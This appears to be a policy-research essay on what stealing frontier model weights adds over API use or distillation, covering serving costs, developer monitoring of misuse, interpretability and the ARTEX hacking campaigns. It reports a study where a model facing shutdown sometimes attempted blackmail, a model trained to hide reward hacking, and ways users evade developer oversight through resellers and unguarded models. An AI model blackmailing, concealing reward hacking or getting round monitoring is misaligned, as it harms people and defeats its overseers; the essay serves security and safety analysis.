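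Outsiders would find that hard to disprove. The researchers who extracted hidden reasoning also gave several open-weight models 90 questions, each followed by the first few words of a closed model's reasoning trace. Kimi K3 continued some of the traces in strikingly similar ways to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The Indian Express reports that a DeepSeek model and Thinking Machines' Inkling did not show such similarities to Claude. But the researchers said their work "cannot causally establish distillation". It would be even harder to show whether the company training a student model had queried the teacher through an API or run it on its own machines.

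The developer can check its account records. If a company's student closely resembled a model that the company had never queried in large numbers, the missing traffic would be suspicious, although some queries could have gone through resellers. A claim of distillation would be least plausible for an unreleased model, because no outsider could have queried it.

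## Use without limits or observers

API requests run on the developer's own servers, or on those of a cloud company that sells access to the model, so the developer has account records to check. It can also charge for each answer, limit how much a customer uses, and change or withdraw the model for everyone at once. A thief with the weights escapes these controls but has to supply computers and the people to operate them.

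| Control | What an API customer faces | What a thief faces |
|---|---|---|
| Price | A charge for every token | The cost of servers, electricity and engineers |
| Rate limits | A cap on each account's use | The capacity of the thief's servers |
| Identity and location checks | Questions about name, payment and country | None from the developer |
| Logs | A record of prompts, answers and habits | Only the records the thief keeps |
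| Bans | Loss of the account | None |
| Patches and withdrawal | Sudden changes to the model, or its removal | None, but no improvements either |

A thief who has the weights pays for computing instead of API access, and the provider's rate limits and other controls no longer apply. If the thief rents servers, the cloud company knows who pays and how many chips are running, and it can end the contract. It doesn't normally read the model's output, but police can ask for its records. A state agency with its own data center avoids this oversight.

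### The price of querying

Price alone does not stop a large rival. CNAS cites Nathan Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. At an illustrative $20 per million tokens, the bill would be

150,000 × $20 = $3 million

400,000 × $20 = $8 million

The true figure depends on the model and on how many of the tokens were prompts, which developers usually charge less for than answers. Three companies shared the total, which is small compared with the tens to hundreds of millions of dollars spent on a leading model.

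Google found another campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to extract reasoning. CNAS converts this to between 1 and 2.5 billion tokens, which would cost $20,000 to $50,000 at the same rate. Also at that rate, the 180 million messages that Anthropic later attributed to five Chinese firms would have cost $34 million to $90 million if they were as long as the earlier exchanges. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that American agencies put the total taken from American models since 2024 at "billions of tokens", which is imprecise if Lambert is right about Claude alone.

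Price matters even less to somebody who wants help with a single crime. A million tokens, roughly the length of the Bible, would cost $20. Some users don't pay at all. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes extortionists who stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

Rate limits are also weak against anyone with enough accounts. The Alibaba campaign made 640,000 exchanges a day but averaged only 26 per account, which a programmer could easily exceed in a working day. A Chinese studio used Claude to play many of the supposed singles on its network of dating apps, generating about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The studio used resellers to obtain and rotate its access.

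Strict vetting seems to work better. Anthropic had observed no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public.

### One server against a fleet

At 8 bits per weight, a model with one trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, or 141 per chip. The model fits, with only 128 gigabytes left for the conversations it is processing.

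Those conversations can take up a lot of memory. For every token in a conversation, the server keeps intermediate results that it will need when it calculates later tokens. Engineers call this store the key-value cache, and its size per token is

2 × layers × numbers per layer × bytes per number

The 2 counts the two sets of numbers, keys and values, that the server stores in each layer for each token. Suppose the model has 80 layers, with 1,024 numbers in each set, and the server stores each number in one byte. Each token then takes 163,840 bytes, and a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes about 16 gigabytes. An AI agent working through a large codebase could easily reach that length. The server would have room for seven such conversations, or somewhat fewer after accounting for the memory its software uses. Some recent designs need a much smaller cache.

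A large operator can link servers and spread one copy of the weights across them, which leaves far more room.

| | One server | Eight linked servers |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 8 | 64 |
| Total memory | 1,128 GB | 9,024 GB |
| One copy of the weights | 1,000 GB | 1,000 GB |
| Left for conversations | 128 GB | 8,024 GB |
| Conversations of 100,000 tokens | 7 | 489 |

Eight times the hardware can hold about seventy times as many long conversations. Real systems lose some of this advantage because they duplicate heavily used parts of the model and their servers spend time exchanging data. But running more conversations together also saves work, because a chip has to read weights from its memory to produce a token and can use one reading for many conversations at once.

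A thief with a single server can run more conversations at once by compressing the weights to 4 bits, as developers often do. The model then takes up 500 gigabytes, which leaves room for 38 long conversations. That might be enough for a criminal group, which could run 38 agents day and night.

Suppose each chip rents for $3 an hour and the compressed model writes 1,000 tokens a second in total. The price and speed are both assumptions, and real figures vary widely with the contract, the model and the length of the conversations. The server would cost $24 an hour, or about $210,000 a year. If it never stood idle, it would write 31.5 billion tokens a year, at $6.67 per million.

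That is a third of the illustrative API price, but the rent is the same when nobody is using the server. A thief who keeps it busy a tenth of the time pays about $67 per million tokens. Under these assumptions, theft saves money on running the model only if the server is busy more than a third of the time, and the thief also has to pay engineers. The developer can keep its machines busy much more easily because it has customers in many time zones.

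A single server would also take 5 to 13 years to write 150 to 400 billion tokens. A thief would need 70 to 185 servers to match the daily volume of the Alibaba campaign, at Lambert's rate of about 9,400 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. So a thief with only one server could get far fewer answers a day than a distiller with thousands of false accounts.

Money may not be enough to buy the hardware. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips. Even 185 servers contain only 1,480, though these are Nvidia chips and not directly comparable with Huawei's.

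### What developers learn by watching

Anthropic's records give some idea of the misuse a developer could no longer see after a theft. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Its September 2026 report on misuse also covers surveillance, fraud, weapons and biology.

One of the biological cases began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but they were to do the work at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated further. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relays that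 disguised the users' locations, and told governments and other AI companies what it had found.

A filter could have blocked the request without revealing any of this. The investigators needed the account's history and its connections to other accounts, and neither would exist for a stolen copy running on someone else's machines.

In another case, a researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis. A thief with a stronger model's weights could have used that model for the same work.

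Monitoring can also reveal activity that the filters allow. A customer of a reseller used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for research on poxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filters allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. They also allowed most of the work in two cases involving toxins. Anthropic banned the researchers' accounts for using Claude from countries it doesn't serve.

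These cases are better evidence that Anthropic can see worrying research than that it has prevented a biological attack. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company would not claim the scientists had intended harm. Anthropic also withheld their names, institutions and countries, so outsiders can't easily check its judgments. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

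The evidence of intent is clearer in weapons development. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software and test-fired a guided rocket. Within hours the group was asking Claude what had gone wrong, so the test appears to have failed. Anthropic therefore learned about the weapon and its apparent failure. If the group had been using a stolen copy of Claude, its questions would have stayed on its own computers.

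Bans often work only temporarily. The operator of the scientists' platform regained access to Claude within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. The operator also changed the platform so that biology prompts Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models. The group in Yemen had already built simulation tools that worked offline, without Claude.

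Observation still has some value, although these failures weaken the case that it stops determined users. Each return took the operator time and gave Anthropic another chance to see what the scientists were doing. The restrictions also pushed some of the most sensitive work onto weaker models.

### Hiding without a theft

An API user who goes through an intermediary can get some of the privacy that a thief has. According to CNAS, intermediaries can hide or blur everything a developer normally sees except the prompts, which have to reach the model to be answered.

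Some legitimate services can, as a side effect, make it harder for model developers to identify and monitor customers. Companies such as OpenRouter give programmers one connection to models from many developers. Each developer may see the routing company's credentials instead of the customer's, and may see only part of what the customer does, because the rest goes to other developers' models. Programmers can also run similar routing software themselves, and then no routing company has records that could identify them.

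Other intermediaries, Chinese resellers known as transfer stations, sell distillers concealment by passing their requests through servers in places such as Hong Kong and Singapore. The largest reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping sites has completed more than 50,000 transactions. Another reseller, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI, too, has told Congress about Chinese companies using third-party routers and unauthorized resellers.

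Contracts can keep even the content of prompts from a model's developer. Amazon promises its cloud customers that it will not share their prompts or the models' answers with the developers. The scientists' platform used a service that kept no record of its customers' data. Users with these arrangements still face any filters that run during use, but the developer may have nothing to examine afterwards.

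A user who hides from the developer by going through a transfer station, or reseller, may be more exposed to others. Anthropic says that operators of transfer stations often save their customers' exchanges and sell them to AI companies for distillation. According to CNAS, some of the traffic also passes through state-linked Chinese telecommunications companies, which have to cooperate with the security services. A Chinese agency may not care, but a foreign spy or a criminal with a valuable secret probably would. A thief who runs the stolen model on their own hardware doesn't have to trust a reseller with their exchanges.

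Users can also get complete privacy from a model they have downloaded or distilled. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's investigators tried to analyze the attack with closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards misclassified the analysis as an attack, so the investigators turned to open-weight models, CBS News reports. Nobody outside the company could interrupt that work.

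A surveillance system in Mali shows how far private use can go with weaker models. A consultant, probably working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to design and program a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. Its software can write a dossier on the user of any phone number without a court order. The finished platform runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban on the consultant's account interrupted development but not the surveillance.

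A Chinese military researcher similarly used Claude to build software that ranks an enemy's air defenses as targets, and connected it to a model on a private network. In both cases, users had a strong closed model do the difficult programming and then ran a private model without supervision. The closed model's developer could observe the programming because the private models were apparently not good enough to do all the work. With stolen weights, the users could have used the stronger model privately for both stages.

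A distiller can run a student model as privately as a thief can run stolen weights, though the developer may detect the queries used to train the student and learn which skills the distiller wants. Anthropic's research suggests that a student can have dangerous biological or cyber abilities even if the collected answers contained little about those subjects. Unlike the distiller, the thief can privately do work that is too difficult for the student, without first sending the developer any revealing prompts.

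### An old copy that nobody can recall

A company can revoke a stolen API key, but it has no similar way to disable stolen weights. OpenAI can't recall its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues report had more than 3 million downloads a month. If a thief had only one copy, police could seize the server that held it, but they couldn't prove that the thief hadn't made another.

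The thief could also pass the copy on. Banerjee suggests in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, an informal list of possible motives, that another country might pay over $100 million for the weights and that ideologically motivated hackers might publish them. Banerjee thinks a government would be much less likely to publish them, because revealing the theft would damage its foreign relations. A sale could be hard to detect, and the developer would then have to deal with several holders instead of one.

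The copy's commercial value falls as newer models appear. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds, anyone could download a model about as good as the stolen one within a year. Banerjee supposes a lag of only a couple of months and doubts that stolen weights would be worth much to a buyer. These estimates are for general ability, but the gap can be larger in a particular field, such as hacking.

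The stolen model keeps all its abilities as it ages. Its training data ends at a fixed date, but the thief can connect it to a search engine for newer information. If it could find a certain kind of software flaw on the day of the theft, it can still find that kind of flaw five years later. Whether that remains useful depends on how much defenders have improved.

Selling access to the stolen model profitably would be difficult. Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia lacks the chips and the scale to compete with OpenAI on price. The economics of a single server support this, since its cost per token rises quickly when there are few customers. The argument is weaker for a large cloud company with idle servers, which could charge less because it would have no training costs to recover. An unreleased model might also attract customers who couldn't find anything as good elsewhere. Banerjee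 expects the developer to respond by releasing its own version and using its larger computing capacity to undercut the thief.

A public service would also let the developer identify its model. Banerjee suggests training the model to give a distinctive response to a secret phrase. The developer could then test a suspicious service by entering the phrase. Brown and colleagues propose a forensic watermark in the weights themselves, which they describe as cheap and reasonably robust. Investigators would normally need the weights file to check for it.

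Further training might weaken a watermark in the weights or a trained response to a secret phrase, though a thief who doesn't know the phrase can't easily tell whether the response is gone. A separate student model trained on the stolen model's answers would not contain the watermarked weights. The thief's simplest precaution is to keep the model private. The developer then has no service to test, and can confirm the theft only by finding a trace of the break-in or obtaining a copy of the file.

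## Studying the model from the inside

Unlike an API customer, someone who runs a stolen copy of a model can record every number it calculates on the way to an answer and measure how the answer would change if one of those numbers changed. Researchers use both kinds of information to study how a model works, what data went into it and where it fails.

### Activations and gradients

Activations are the numbers a model calculates while it processes a text. They change with every token, while the weights stay the same. A gradient measures how much one number in the calculation would change if another changed slightly. Researchers use gradients to train models and to find out which activations affect an answer.

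A toy model might have only two weights, 4 and 0.5, and multiply its input by the first and then the result by the second. For an input of 3, the activation is 4 × 3 = 12 and the output is 0.5 × 12 = 6. The gradient of the output with respect to the activation is 0.5, because raising the activation by 1 raises the output by 0.5. The gradient with respect to the first weight is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. An API customer would see only the output, not the activation or the gradients.

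A language model does this on a much larger scale. A model with 80 layers that passes 8,000 numbers from each layer to the next would produce 640,000 activations per token, not counting those inside the layers. For a 1,000-token answer, they would take up about 1.3 gigabytes, compared with about 4 kilobytes for the text. Few customers would want this data, and gradients would take extra computing to produce. Sharing the numbers would also expose how the model works, which the developer is trying to protect.

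A distiller has the student's activations and gradients. But two models can give the same answer through different calculations, so studying the student may reveal little about how the teacher works.

### Unwritten steps in an answer

People can't understand a list of 8,000 activations just by reading it, so researchers in interpretability, the study of how models calculate their answers, look for ways to translate it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced a method called the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and tested it mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

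After its last layer, a model multiplies its list of activations by a table, W, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. An older method, the logit lens, applies W to the lists from earlier layers too. This works poorly in the early layers, which represent information differently from the last one. The Jacobian lens corrects for the difference. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculated

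J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ ]

Here h_ℓ is the list of activations at layer ℓ and h_final is the list at the last layer. The fraction stands for a table of gradients, called a Jacobian, which shows how each number in the last list responds to a small change in each number in the earlier one. E is the average over 1,000 prompts, and over the current token and all later ones. Leaving out a rescaling step, the scores for layer ℓ are then

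W J_ℓ h_ℓ

The tokens with the highest scores are words that the activations make the model more likely to write, either immediately or later on.

In one test, the researchers had the model complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens found it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the part of the activations that stood for "spider" with the part for "ant", the answer changed to 6.

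They repeated this with 50 questions that each had an unstated middle step. The answer changed to fit the new middle step 54% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the sequence of layers than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model works out the animal first and then uses it to find the number. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the activations for "spider" already contained some of the answer "8".

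The lens captures only a small part of what a model computes. About 25 of its words are active at a time, and they account for no more than a tenth of the variation in the activations. When the researchers suppressed the most active words, Sonnet 4.5 could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell almost to zero.

Another experiment shows the same division. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped its activations for "Spanish" and "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still used fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

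So a thief with this method could read some of a stolen model's intermediate steps, including steps missing from its reasoning trace, but would miss much of its routine processing. The lens can also name only single-token concepts, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, is enthusiastic but adds that the lens identifies what information a model is holding and reveals little about how the model calculated it.

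### What auditors gain from internal access

Auditors who test a model for dangerous behavior often have the same access to it as a customer. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that this is not enough. Their discussion of what access auditors need included interpretability, fine-tuning and adversarial attacks. Later the same year, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defended black-box access, in which the auditor sees only a model's outputs, as the necessary minimum, on the grounds that its results reflect how the model would behave in practice and that it avoids some of the risks of giving outsiders more access. The paper left open when auditors need stronger access.

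Gurnee and colleagues have since provided some of the best evidence that they sometimes do. The researchers made Sonnet 4.5 an assistant with email access at a fictional company, where it learned that an executive who planned to shut it down that day was having an affair. The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, and an auditor with only API access might have stopped investigating at that point.

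The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model was reading the emails. When the researchers suppressed the activations for these and similar words, the model stated that the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs but still refused in the great majority, often on ethical grounds, so recognizing the test only partly explained its good behavior.

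They also examined an experimental model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the program grading its answers, and to conceal this aim. The lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's responses, even to questions as ordinary as "What is 17 times 23?" It showed neither word in a comparison model without the hidden aim. The older logit lens, applied to the experimental model at the same point, showed neither word.

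The researchers in this second case knew what the model was hiding. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the lens would reveal every harmful plan, because a well-practiced behavior might bypass the activations it reads. The reviewer expects the lens to produce many false alarms and to be most useful for suggesting what to investigate. A state that wanted to use a stolen model for sensitive work would have similar reasons to examine it, since the state couldn't realistically ask the developer whether the model behaves differently when it appears to be under test.

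### Inferring the training data

Models memorize some passages from their training data and can repeat them word for word. Researchers have extracted such passages by having models generate text, including commercial models whose weights they didn't have. A thief with the weights can search for longer and without filters or account bans. The thief can also check what probability the model gives to a suspected passage. An unusually high probability suggests that the passage was in the training data.

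The weights can't contain everything the model trained on. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) note in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* that a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes. A training set of 15 trillion tokens, at about four bytes of text per token, would take up 60 terabytes. Fine-tuning data is often smaller than a gigabyte, so a model can memorize a much larger share of it.

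Morris and colleagues tried to infer fine-tuning data by comparing a model's weights before and after the training. The difference shows the direction in which the data moved the model. They then took a collection of public documents and used gradients to estimate how training on each one would move the original weights. Their method searches for a set of documents that makes this sum as large as possible:

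Σ ⟨g(x), θ_after − θ_before⟩

In this formula, g(x) is the change that document x would cause, and θ is the weights. The documents have to work well together. Choosing the 1,000 best individual matches produced many similar documents and did worse than random selection on three classification tasks.

For those tasks, the researchers fine-tuned a model with 355 million parameters on 10,000 examples. They used it to label 10,000 Wikipedia passages, selected 1,000 of them and trained a new model on those. The last column below shows how much of the gap the selection closed between training on random passages and training on the real data.

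| Task | Random passages | Selected passages | Real training data | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, 4 topics | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% | 64% |
| Factual articles, 14 categories | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% | 41% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% | 33% |

Training on the random passages is a form of distillation, because the new model learns from the original model's labels. The difference between the first two columns is therefore roughly what the weights add when both sides train on 1,000 answers. The paper's abstract gives only the news result, which is the best of the three. The comparison probably also overstates the method's advantage, since a distiller who had labels for all 10,000 passages could train on all of them.

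The researchers also fine-tuned two Llama models to predict web text. They measured the results by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better and has a minimum of 1.

| Documents used for training | Llama, 3 billion parameters | Llama, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.31 | 4.15 |
| Most probable according to the fine-tuned model | 2.76 | 2.63 |
| Selected with gradients | 2.30 | 2.61 |
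| Real training data | 2.01 | 2.15 |

On the smaller model, using gradients was hardly better than picking the documents to which the fine-tuned model assigned the highest probability. The second method needs only output probabilities, so access to the internals added almost nothing there.

The selected documents were substitutes for the real data, even when they were good for training. In the Llama tests, they were barely more similar to the real data than random documents were. The method may be better at finding real data that is already public, since the results improved as the researchers mixed more of the original examples into the collection. A rival might use it to learn which public data sets a developer had fine-tuned on.

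Someone who stole a flagship model would probably have more trouble. The method needs the weights from before fine-tuning. Meta publishes these for Llama, but a thief might not have taken them. Morris and colleagues tested models with no more than 3 billion parameters and did not try to infer pre-training data. Leading models also learn a great deal through reinforcement learning, which leaves no fixed set of answers for a thief to recover.

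### Architecture and trade secrets

A thief can learn a model's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together, much more reliably than its training data. Developers of closed models often keep even the number of parameters secret, but the weights file reveals it immediately. The number and dimensions of the tables in the file also show how many layers the model has and the length of the list of activations that each layer passes to the next.

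Some features, such as the number of attention heads, are harder to see. Attention heads are the parts of a model that bring in information from earlier tokens. In the small language model in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), six heads share tables with 384 rows and 384 columns, and each head uses 64 rows. Twelve heads with 32 rows each would fit in tables of the same size, so a thief without the developer's code would have to try such possibilities until the model produced sensible text.

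Banerjee argues that thieves would gain few insights for AI research, because weights reveal the architecture "but not much else". The weights don't show the order of the training data, how quickly the developer changed them during training, or which experiments failed.

Banerjee makes an exception for a model that has trade secrets in its weights. If OpenAI trained a model on internal documents about its methods, a thief might be able to learn those methods by asking the model. The same could apply to a model that keeps learning while people use it. A commenter on his essay doubted this, writing that current leading models don't explain the methods behind their own training and that those methods are probably not in their training data. The commenter also thought Banerjee might be underrating the architecture, since a file that stores the model as a software object can reveal more of the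 design than a plain list of numbers.

A developer probably wouldn't put its secrets into a model on public sale, because it would be relying on trained refusals to keep millions of customers from extracting them, and a distiller could try as well. A model that only the developer's own researchers use is more likely to contain them. Those researchers would benefit from a model that could answer questions about the company's past experiments, and the developer might worry less about what it could reveal to them. But Banerjee points out that anyone able to steal the weights has probably already stolen many of the developer's algorithmic secrets. The thief could then learn them faster by reading the original documents than by asking the model.

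### What a rival can study without stealing

A rival laboratory can already study the activations and gradients of its own models, and everyone else can download an open-weight model to study. Casper and colleagues mention in their survey of open-weight models that the release of DeepSeek R1 enabled independent safety research on a model close to the frontier.

The Jacobian lens spread to open-weight models within days. On 10 July, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *Welcome to the J-Space* that their website, Neuronpedia, offered the lens for 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families. They had prepared lenses for 36 models in all, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The Hugging Face page *jacobian lens* offers downloadable lenses built with Anthropic's software.

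The reviewer also reproduced the main findings on a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, and reported that a lens worked well when calculated from only 10 prompts of 128 tokens. That would take little enough computation to be practical even for the largest models, so a well-equipped laboratory could probably build a lens for Kimi K3. But the method may not work on every model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* describes an unsuccessful attempt on a model from 2019, far smaller and weaker than the ones Anthropic studied.

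Anthropic also used its findings to develop a training method, which other developers can try on their own models because Anthropic published it. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write about ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. Its behavior improved even when nobody interrupted. On a test of whether it would admit that an earlier bug report was fabricated, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers suppressed the ethical concepts that the training had added to the model's activations, the score rose to 0.22.

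A rival that wants to understand language models in general gains little from stealing one, because it can study open models instead. It would gain more if the closed model had an unusual architecture, or if leading developers stopped publishing their interpretability research. Open models are much less useful for learning about one particular closed model. A thief can privately search the stolen copy for weaknesses that also exist in the deployed original, because the two have identical weights, although the developer's filters may still block attempts to exploit them.

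## What the differences change for misuse

The case for treating theft as mainly a misuse problem is that only a thief gets all three of these: the strongest model, the ability to remove its refusals, and a place to run it where the developer can't see. An API customer may use an equally strong model, but only under the developer's safeguards and supervision. A distiller can run the student model without either, but it is weaker than the original.

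This combination makes little difference for many crimes, because free models can already write phishing emails, and some projects split easily into harmless-looking API requests. It matters most for work that is too hard for free models and too obviously harmful for closed ones, such as breaking into well-defended networks through unknown flaws. How much theft adds to misuse therefore depends on who wants to do such work, whether they could steal a model for it, and what they would do otherwise.

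### Who could steal a model, and who could use one

The table gives rough judgments, since there is no public case of anyone misusing a stolen flagship.

| Actor | Could it steal the weights? | Could it run them? | What would they add? | What can it do instead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | Very unlikely | A compressed copy at most | Expertise that the group lacks | Download an open-weight model |
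| Criminal business | Possibly, by buying access | Yes, for a few users | Success against harder targets | Use open-weight models or stolen API keys |
| State service | Most likely of the four | Yes | Capability beyond the models it already has | Use its own hackers with domestic or open-weight models |
| Insider or activist | An insider could, an outsider probably couldn't | Has no need to | Nothing, except to others after publication | Support developers who publish their weights |

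Small groups already have models they can use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* describes a Chinese-speaking person in Zhuhai who connected a DeepSeek model to an agent program and directed the agent over Telegram. The agent searched for known flaws in internet-facing software and tried to exploit three of them on its own. All three attempts failed because the targets required a login or had turned automatic login off. The person's manual attacks did somewhat better, and one took data through a Citrix product. The person had also set up four other Chinese models and tried Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Someone like this might get much further with a flagship model without safeguards, but has no realistic way to steal one and would struggle to pay for the servers.

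One person can still do a lot of damage without it. ARTEX, an open-source program from China, gives a language model the tools to plan and carry out intrusions. Somebody used it against South Korean financial institutions, and the American security company CrowdStrike thinks this was probably an individual based in China, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that, according to the FBI, the personal information of about 67,000 people was stolen in those attacks.

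A criminal business has a better chance of stealing weights, because it can hire specialists or buy a way in. CrowdStrike found 30% more advertisements from hackers selling access to their targets, according to HuffPost Greece's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερς συνιστούν τη μεγαλύτερη απειλή κατασκοπείας για τις εταιρείες τεχνολογίας* (2026). But criminals have cheaper options, such as stealing the keys that customers use to pay for AI models. Amazon's researchers caught ARTEX users hunting for these keys, then using the stolen ones to pay for the model use needed to find more. This gives criminals free use of a closed model, though with its safeguards still on.

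The safeguards may not matter much to a business that needs help with only part of a job. A Chinese startup of about ten people that sells hacking tools asked ChatGPT for help with a module to decrypt a Signal database copied from a think tank employee's computer. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that the startup had at least four hacking groups as customers and charged $44,500 to $74,000 for its software.

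State services are the most likely thieves. CrowdStrike (2026) attributed more than 58% of state-sponsored intrusions at technology companies in the year to March 2026 to China-linked groups. North Korean agents take remote IT jobs under false names to gather intelligence and earn money for their government. But CrowdStrike named no victims, and its figures cover the whole technology industry, so they don't show that anyone has tried to steal model weights.

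It is less clear how much a state's hackers would gain from a stolen flagship. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research company, found that state-linked Chinese groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine work to AI. It couldn't always identify the model, but DeepSeek's were popular. Its chief analyst, Charles Li, told reporters that Western models were highly sought after but had much stricter guardrails. These groups would therefore probably welcome an unguarded Claude. But TeamT5 had not yet seen them use Kimi K3, which was stronger than DeepSeek's models and free to download. It thought K3 was too expensive for them to run, and a stolen flagship could easily be too expensive as well. A central agency with its own data center might accept that cost even if its contractors would not.

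An insider or activist who plans to publish the weights doesn't have to run them. Banerjee thinks outside hacktivists are very unlikely to steal weights, unless AI makes attacking so much easier than defending that weak groups can break into a leading laboratory. An employee with the right access faces fewer obstacles. For example, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked one of its models. Publishing the weights gives everyone else in the table a copy, so the thief's own skill and money don't limit the harm.

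### Two hundred targets and a free model

On 17 October 2026, a Chinese espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda began using ARTEX. Over the next 11 days, the group attacked more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries from a single ARTEX controller, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The targets included foreign ministries, telecom providers, and American defense and semiconductor companies. Vapor Panda ran ARTEX mostly on a DeepSeek model, but also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify.

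The count of successful attacks depends on the standard of proof. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike told the news site CyberScoop the group had compromised about 140 of its targets, including cases where the company had only moderate confidence. CrowdStrike confirmed further activity inside nine organizations.

The AI mostly added speed. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that a hacker typing by hand typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while the rate with ARTEX could exceed 1,500. The agents tried another route when one failed, but their techniques were familiar. In the attack on a Greek government body, the operator supplied a 2022 file, taken from the mail server, with authentication keys that probably nobody had changed since. The agent used the keys to forge an administrator's credentials and read people's mail. Replacing the keys would have blocked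 that route for any model, however strong.

Price helps explain the choice of model. Vapor Panda's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens during one intrusion. In simulated attacks run by AISI, the British institute that tests AI models, 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). At the same rates, the intrusion's tokens would have cost about $1,190 with Claude and $17 with DeepSeek.

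The campaign is good evidence that attackers will heavily use a capable model with weak safeguards. An FBI alert of 13 November supports this, reporting that DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common choice among ARTEX users, who liked their ability, low cost and lack of visible guardrails when the user describes the work as penetration testing (authorized hacking to find weaknesses).

The Vapor Panda case is much weaker evidence about stolen models, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and the group didn't need to steal them. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* reports only that the group may have run the model itself, and that it may also have paid for subscriptions to other models. If the group used DeepSeek's API, DeepSeek could have seen the attacks and cut them off.

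There is also no comparison with a stronger model. A flagship model without safeguards might or might not have got into the 60 or so targets that the campaign failed to breach. An experienced operator also stepped in at decision points. The campaign therefore shows what skilled hackers can do with a weaker model. It doesn't show how much a stronger model could help unskilled people, which is part of the fear about stolen weights.

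### The same freedom some months later

If anyone can soon download a model as good as the stolen one and remove its refusals, theft brings forward a danger that would have arisen anyway. How far forward depends on how long open-weight models take to match the stolen one.

In July 2026, AISI tested how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking. It used 70 short tasks, some within reach of a data analyst and others hard for experts. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Epoch AI has also measured the lag in general ability and, more recently, in hacking. Its *Open-weight models* ranks GLM-5.3 first among open models at hacking.

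| Measurement | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, on models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
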